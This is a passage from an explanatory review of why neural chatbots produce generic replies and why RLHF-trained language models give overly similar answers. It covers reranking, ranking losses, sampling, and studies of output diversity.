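apart from a term that is the same for every reply. The second part measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. "Twenty-five" suggests a question about age, while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. The program can't compute this part until a reply is complete, so it first makes a long list of candidates by beam search and then reranks them. A second network, which Li and colleagues trained with messages and replies swapped, supplies p(x | y). As Jiang and de Rijke point out, this takes extra training time and works only if the list is varied enough.

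### The same networks with different replies

Li and colleagues used both scores only when choosing a reply. They trained the underlying LSTMs with the usual maximum-likelihood objective.

| Test set | Choice of reply | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Most probable, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Most probable, greedy | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | Prior probability subtracted | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
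| Twitter | Reranked with the second network | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film dialogue | Most probable, beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film dialogue | Prior probability subtracted | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.0660 |
| Film dialogue | Reranked with the second network | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

On film dialogue, the subtraction more than tripled distinct-1. Reranking helped less, probably because the lists from beam search contained almost nothing but dull replies. Ordinary search had produced replies much duller than the training data. Only 0.45 percent of the sentences in the subtitle training set contain "I don't know", far below the share of stock replies in the output.

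Human judges compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred the reranked ones to those from ordinary beam search by an average of 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14. This margin is modest, given that the judges were told to prefer specific replies. The printed examples show a clearer change. For "How come you never say it?", the ordinary program produced "I don't know", and the program with the subtraction produced "Because I don't want to hurt you". The top two candidates for "How old are you?" became "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four", but the third was "Long", and the top answer to "What is your name?" was "Blue!"

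These ages count against the erasure argument. If the decoder had lost the message completely, p(y | x) would equal p(y) for every reply, and the score would reduce to (1 − λ) log p(y), so "I don't know" would still come first. Subtracting the prior probability brought ages to the top instead, so the decoder must have kept at least the subject of the question. The reranked replies are weaker evidence of this, because the second network might have supplied the connection to the message. The question and the answers are short, so a decoder could still lose the message during a longer reply.

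Reranking can favor replies that copy words from the question. In an example from *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021), the question was "What have you done with him in the bar last night?" The ordinary network answered "Nothing at all", while the reranked reply was "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night." The copied words make the question easier to guess from the reply, which raises the score without adding information.

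### Subtraction in later language models

Context-aware decoding applies the same idea to current language models, one word at a time. The program runs the model twice for each word, once with a context c, such as a document the user has supplied, and once without it. It then ranks the possible next words by

(1 + α) log p(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − α log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the user's question. Dividing by 1 + α turns this into Li and colleagues' score with λ = α/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

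Suppose that, according to the document, a company has moved from Porto to Lisbon, but most of the model's training text places it in Porto. With the document, the model gives "Porto" a probability of 0.5 and "Lisbon" 0.3. Without it, the figures are 0.8 and 0.05. At α = 1, "Porto" scores −1.16 and "Lisbon" 0.59, so the program writes "Lisbon". In this invented case, the transformer still favours what it learned in training, even though it has access to the document at every word. The subtraction corrects this, but it requires a second run of the model and carries the same risk of promoting odd words.

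Zhou and colleagues build a similar subtraction into training. They damage the conversation X in one of the ways that Sankar and colleagues had used for testing, or in a similar way, and call the result X′. The reward for a reply is

R = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

The reply "I don't know" is about as probable after a damaged conversation as after an intact one, so it gets a score near zero. A reply that depends on what the other person said gets a higher score. The method also penalizes the network for a reply whose probability hardly changes when the conversation does.

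Zhou and colleagues measured how much damaging the conversation raised perplexity on the human replies. The average rise grew from 2.71 to 3.69 for a transformer trained on everyday conversations, and from 1.94 to 2.37 for an LSTM trained on film subtitles. The transformer's results varied a lot between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 1.18 and 1.65, so its improvement could be partly chance. The measure also closely resembles the training objective. Still, both models depended more on the conversation, on average, without any change to how they received it.

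### Word selection and word ordering

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, looked for the cause in likelihood training itself. They split the training penalty for a reply into two parts:

−log p(y | x) = −log p(S | x) − log p(y | S, x)

Here S is the unordered set of words in the reply. The first part of the equation covers choosing those words, and the second covers ordering them. The equation is exact because a reply determines its own set of words. It describes only the penalty, not the steps a decoder goes through.

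For word selection, Wu and colleagues consider a message with several recorded replies. After "I would add Metropolis to the list", some people say they love the film, one praises its background art and another its director. By their analysis, a model trained on likelihood does best when it gives each word a probability proportional to its frequency across all these replies, so "film" gets more than "director" or "art". The more distinct replies a message has, the less probability each one can have. For word ordering, they argue that the message drops out of the formula almost completely when the reply is specific, so the model mainly learns grammar.

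Both arguments rest on doubtful assumptions. The analysis of word selection multiplies the probabilities of words as if they were independent. But a decoder predicts each word from the ones before it, and can make "director" very likely after "Fritz is really a good". The analysis of word ordering assumes that, for a given set of words S, nearly all the probability goes to universal replies that use some of those words. But S contains all the words of the reply, so no ordering of a set that includes "Fritz" can produce "I don't know".

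The conclusion about ordering could be right for a simpler reason. Most sets of words have only a few grammatical orders, so once the words are chosen, the message can have little effect on their order. The message would then affect almost only the choice of words, where frequent replies have the advantage shown in the example of the 1,000 people.

### A ranking loss

Wu and colleagues' remedy doesn't depend on this analysis. They added a second term to the training penalty:

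loss = −log p(y | x) + λ max(0, γ + log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y | x))

The reply y⁻ is drawn at random from the training data. If the true reply is more probable than the random one by at least the margin γ, the added term is zero. Otherwise training raises the probability of the true reply relative to the random one. Stock replies turn up often as y⁻, so the network learns to make them less probable after messages they did not answer. The effect is close to subtracting the prior probability, but it is built into training.

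They tested the loss on 6 million message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network, using LSTMs with attention. For each of 100 messages, three annotators labelled ten replies from each system. They labelled a reply unusable if it was irrelevant or not fluent, and merely acceptable if it could serve as a reply but gave little information, as generic replies such as "Me too" do.

| System | Unusable | Acceptable | Informative | Distinct-1 | Perplexity |
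|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 0.129 | 110.0 |
| With mutual-information reranking | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% | 0.140 | 110.0 |
| Latent-variable model | 50.8% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 0.147 | 96.9 |
| With ranking loss | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% | 0.163 | 85.6 |
| With ranking loss and reranking | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% | 0.167 | 85.6 |

The basic model had access to the message at every word it generated, and about a quarter of its replies were informative. The ranking loss raised that share to more than a third without changing the architecture. About half of each system's replies were unusable, so irrelevance was a bigger problem here than genericness. The annotators rated ten candidate replies per message, most of which a chatbot would never have shown.

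Perplexity fell from 110.0 to 85.6, which is surprising because the added term pulls the network away from pure likelihood. Wu and colleagues report that the network learned faster with the new loss, although each pass through the data took longer. All the systems trained for seven passes, so part of the gain in informative replies may have come from the network learning more in the same number of passes.

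Wu and colleagues found that reranking had only a small effect, and concluded that generic replies come from how the model learns, not how it searches for a reply. But their test put reranking at a disadvantage. They used a beam of 10, which gives the second network only a short list of similar candidates to choose from, while Li and colleagues had used a beam of 200. The narrow beam may not explain the whole difference, though, because Li and colleagues found that reducing theirs to 20 lowered BLEU only slightly.

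### Latent variables

The latent-variable model in the table, a design by Zhao and colleagues, deals directly with the fact that one message has many good replies. Before it writes anything, the program draws a list of random numbers, z, and the decoder receives z along with the context. The probability of a reply is then an average over all the values that z could take:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z, x) p(z | x) dz

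In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose one range of z comes to represent the 200 film plans. Within that range, each of those replies has a probability of 0.005, and "I don't know" has a probability near zero. Even a search for the most probable reply would then find a specific one. Another draw of z would lead to another kind of answer.

This works only if the network uses z, and posterior collapse often prevents that. In Wu and colleagues' ratings, the share of informative replies was 3 percentage points higher for the latent-variable model than for the attention model. Zhou and colleagues found that such a model was also somewhat more sensitive to damage to the conversation than an ordinary one (3.25 against 2.71 on everyday dialogue).

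### Sampling and unlikelihood training

Random choice can also come in at the level of words. A program that samples often adjusts the probabilities first with a temperature T:

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 makes the most probable options even more likely, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If we apply the formula to whole replies in the example of the 1,000 people, "I don't know" comes up 3 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 48 percent at 0.5 and 0.6 percent at 2. Real programs apply the formula to each word, so the figures would differ.

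Sampling also introduces mistakes. If each word has a 2 percent chance of being unsuitable, a ten-word reply has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one such word. Programs therefore usually exclude the least probable words. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps only words that are at least, for example, a tenth as probable as the most probable word. Li and colleagues considered sampling but rejected it because they thought it better to find the right objective than to "add noise" to an inadequate one.

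Unlikelihood training works on the probabilities themselves. For each unwanted word w, it adds a penalty of

−log(1 − p(w))

which is 0.01 when the word has a probability of 0.01, 0.7 at one half and 2.3 at 0.9. The developer decides which words to penalize. They can be words the reply already contains, to prevent repetition, or words that the model uses more often than people do. Penalizing overused words makes stock phrases less probable, but it doesn't make the replacement fit the message. A network could satisfy the penalty with rare words on the wrong topic.

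### One answer to many questions, and many similar answers to one

Current chatbots can look up any part of the conversation when choosing each word, and they usually choose by sampling, but researchers still describe their answers as too alike. They mostly mean that a model gives similar answers when different people ask the same open-ended question, whereas older chatbots gave the same answer to many different messages.

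The mutual information between messages and replies, averaged over all pairs, shows how far apart these faults are:

I = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the variety of replies over all messages, and H(y | x) is the variety of replies to a single message. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common messages. A chatbot that always answers "I don't know" has no variety of either kind, so I, the difference between the two, is 0. A chatbot with a different fixed answer for each message has an H(y) of about 10 bits and an H(y | x) of 0, so I is about 10 bits, the highest possible value. Its replies are perfect by Li and colleagues' criterion, even though it always gives the same answer to the same question.

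In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of variety in 7-billion-parameter models that summarise Reddit posts. One version had supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on good examples. Another had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and further training steers the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward.

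Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Kirk and colleagues measured the variety among the 16 summaries of each post, and then among summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. They used the length-corrected version of distinct-n and a measure of similarity in meaning. RLHF greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, but reduced it much less among summaries of different posts. A third measure, based on contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference in either case.

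Kirk and colleagues take the small loss of diversity across different posts as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards a particular style whatever the input. This is the closest modern parallel to the generic reply, but a summary has to follow its post, which leaves little room for stock answers. They also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better.

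### How similar are the answers to an open question?

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations. To measure how alike two answers were, they used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

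Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey". Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 made near-identical answers less common, but 61 percent of the pairs still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs make a poor standard of comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs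 was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, compared with 90.2 percent of answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so these figures exaggerate the general pattern.

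Nobody has good figures for how often people would choose the river as a metaphor for time. It is one of the oldest such metaphors, and a model that learned human habits faithfully would use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid human writers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results as a baseline.

The random pairs do provide evidence on the older problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to different requests, the median similarity was 0.11, and no higher when both answers came from the same model. A chatbot that answered everything with "I don't know" would score 1. Current models clearly don't do that, at least with requests of this kind. But a request for a product description largely determines the subject of the answer, unlike a remark such as "I'm losing my grip." Embeddings also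 strongly reflect the topic, so comparing them could miss a formula that a model repeats with only the subject changed.

### Why training on preferences narrows the answers

In RLHF, training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the earlier model. The ideal result has a known formula:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward. A small difference in reward can have a large effect because of the division by β. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers that the old model found equally probable, and β is 0.1. Under the usual model of preferences, the reward difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the new model gives the preferred answer 98 percent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this happens in general and that RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority's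 preference. Without the penalty the outcome can be more extreme. Among answers with equal rewards, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, a model loses nothing by putting all its probability on one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add that people tend to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct and checked whether the raters found the more typical answer more helpful. As a measure of typicality, they used the log probability of the answer under a language model that had not yet gone through such training. The reward then has the form

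r = r_true + a log p_old(y | x)

and the weight a came out at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another. If several answers are equally good, putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x)^(1 + a/β)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a joke that was twice as probable as another becomes about a hundred times as probable.

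In the older chatbots, beam search looked for the most probable reply in a network whose probabilities were well spread out. In present models, according to *Verbalized Sampling*, preference training concentrates the probabilities themselves, so even a random draw tends to return the most typical answer. Raising the exponent from 1 to 2 is the same as halving the temperature, which raised "I don't know" from 3 to 48 percent in the example of the 1,000 people.

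Under the formula, a larger β should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, the summaries of one post became less varied. Preferences also don't account for all of the loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through each stage of training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning alone removed 62 percent of the variety in the version that reasons before answering, and 38 percent in the other. By the end, 16 answers to one prompt contained the equivalent of about 1.8 different ones, down from 3.4 before these stages.

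Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs vary more than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Losing variety may also do no harm if the missing answers were bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore counts only answers that reach a certain standard. It reports that models trained on preferences vary less in wording and sentence structure.

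### Asking for variety

Once the probabilities are this concentrated, a higher temperature may not help. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which a model should choose evenly among several options, but over 94 percent of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the options' scores exceeded 14, making the top option more than a million times as probable as another. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as probable.

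To get more varied answers, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The most typical single joke is always the same one, but a typical list of five contains different jokes. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time.

The probabilities may contribute little to this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for many answers, in tests where a model could give up to 50. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 89.8 percent of the possible answers, and the original wording of the technique covered 68.6 percent. With a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6 and 79.2 percent. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends far fewer answers for creative tasks, about five, because quality drops when the list gets too long.

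Rewording a request for a single answer also has some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the most effective prompt lowered the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and many more answers fitted no clear category.
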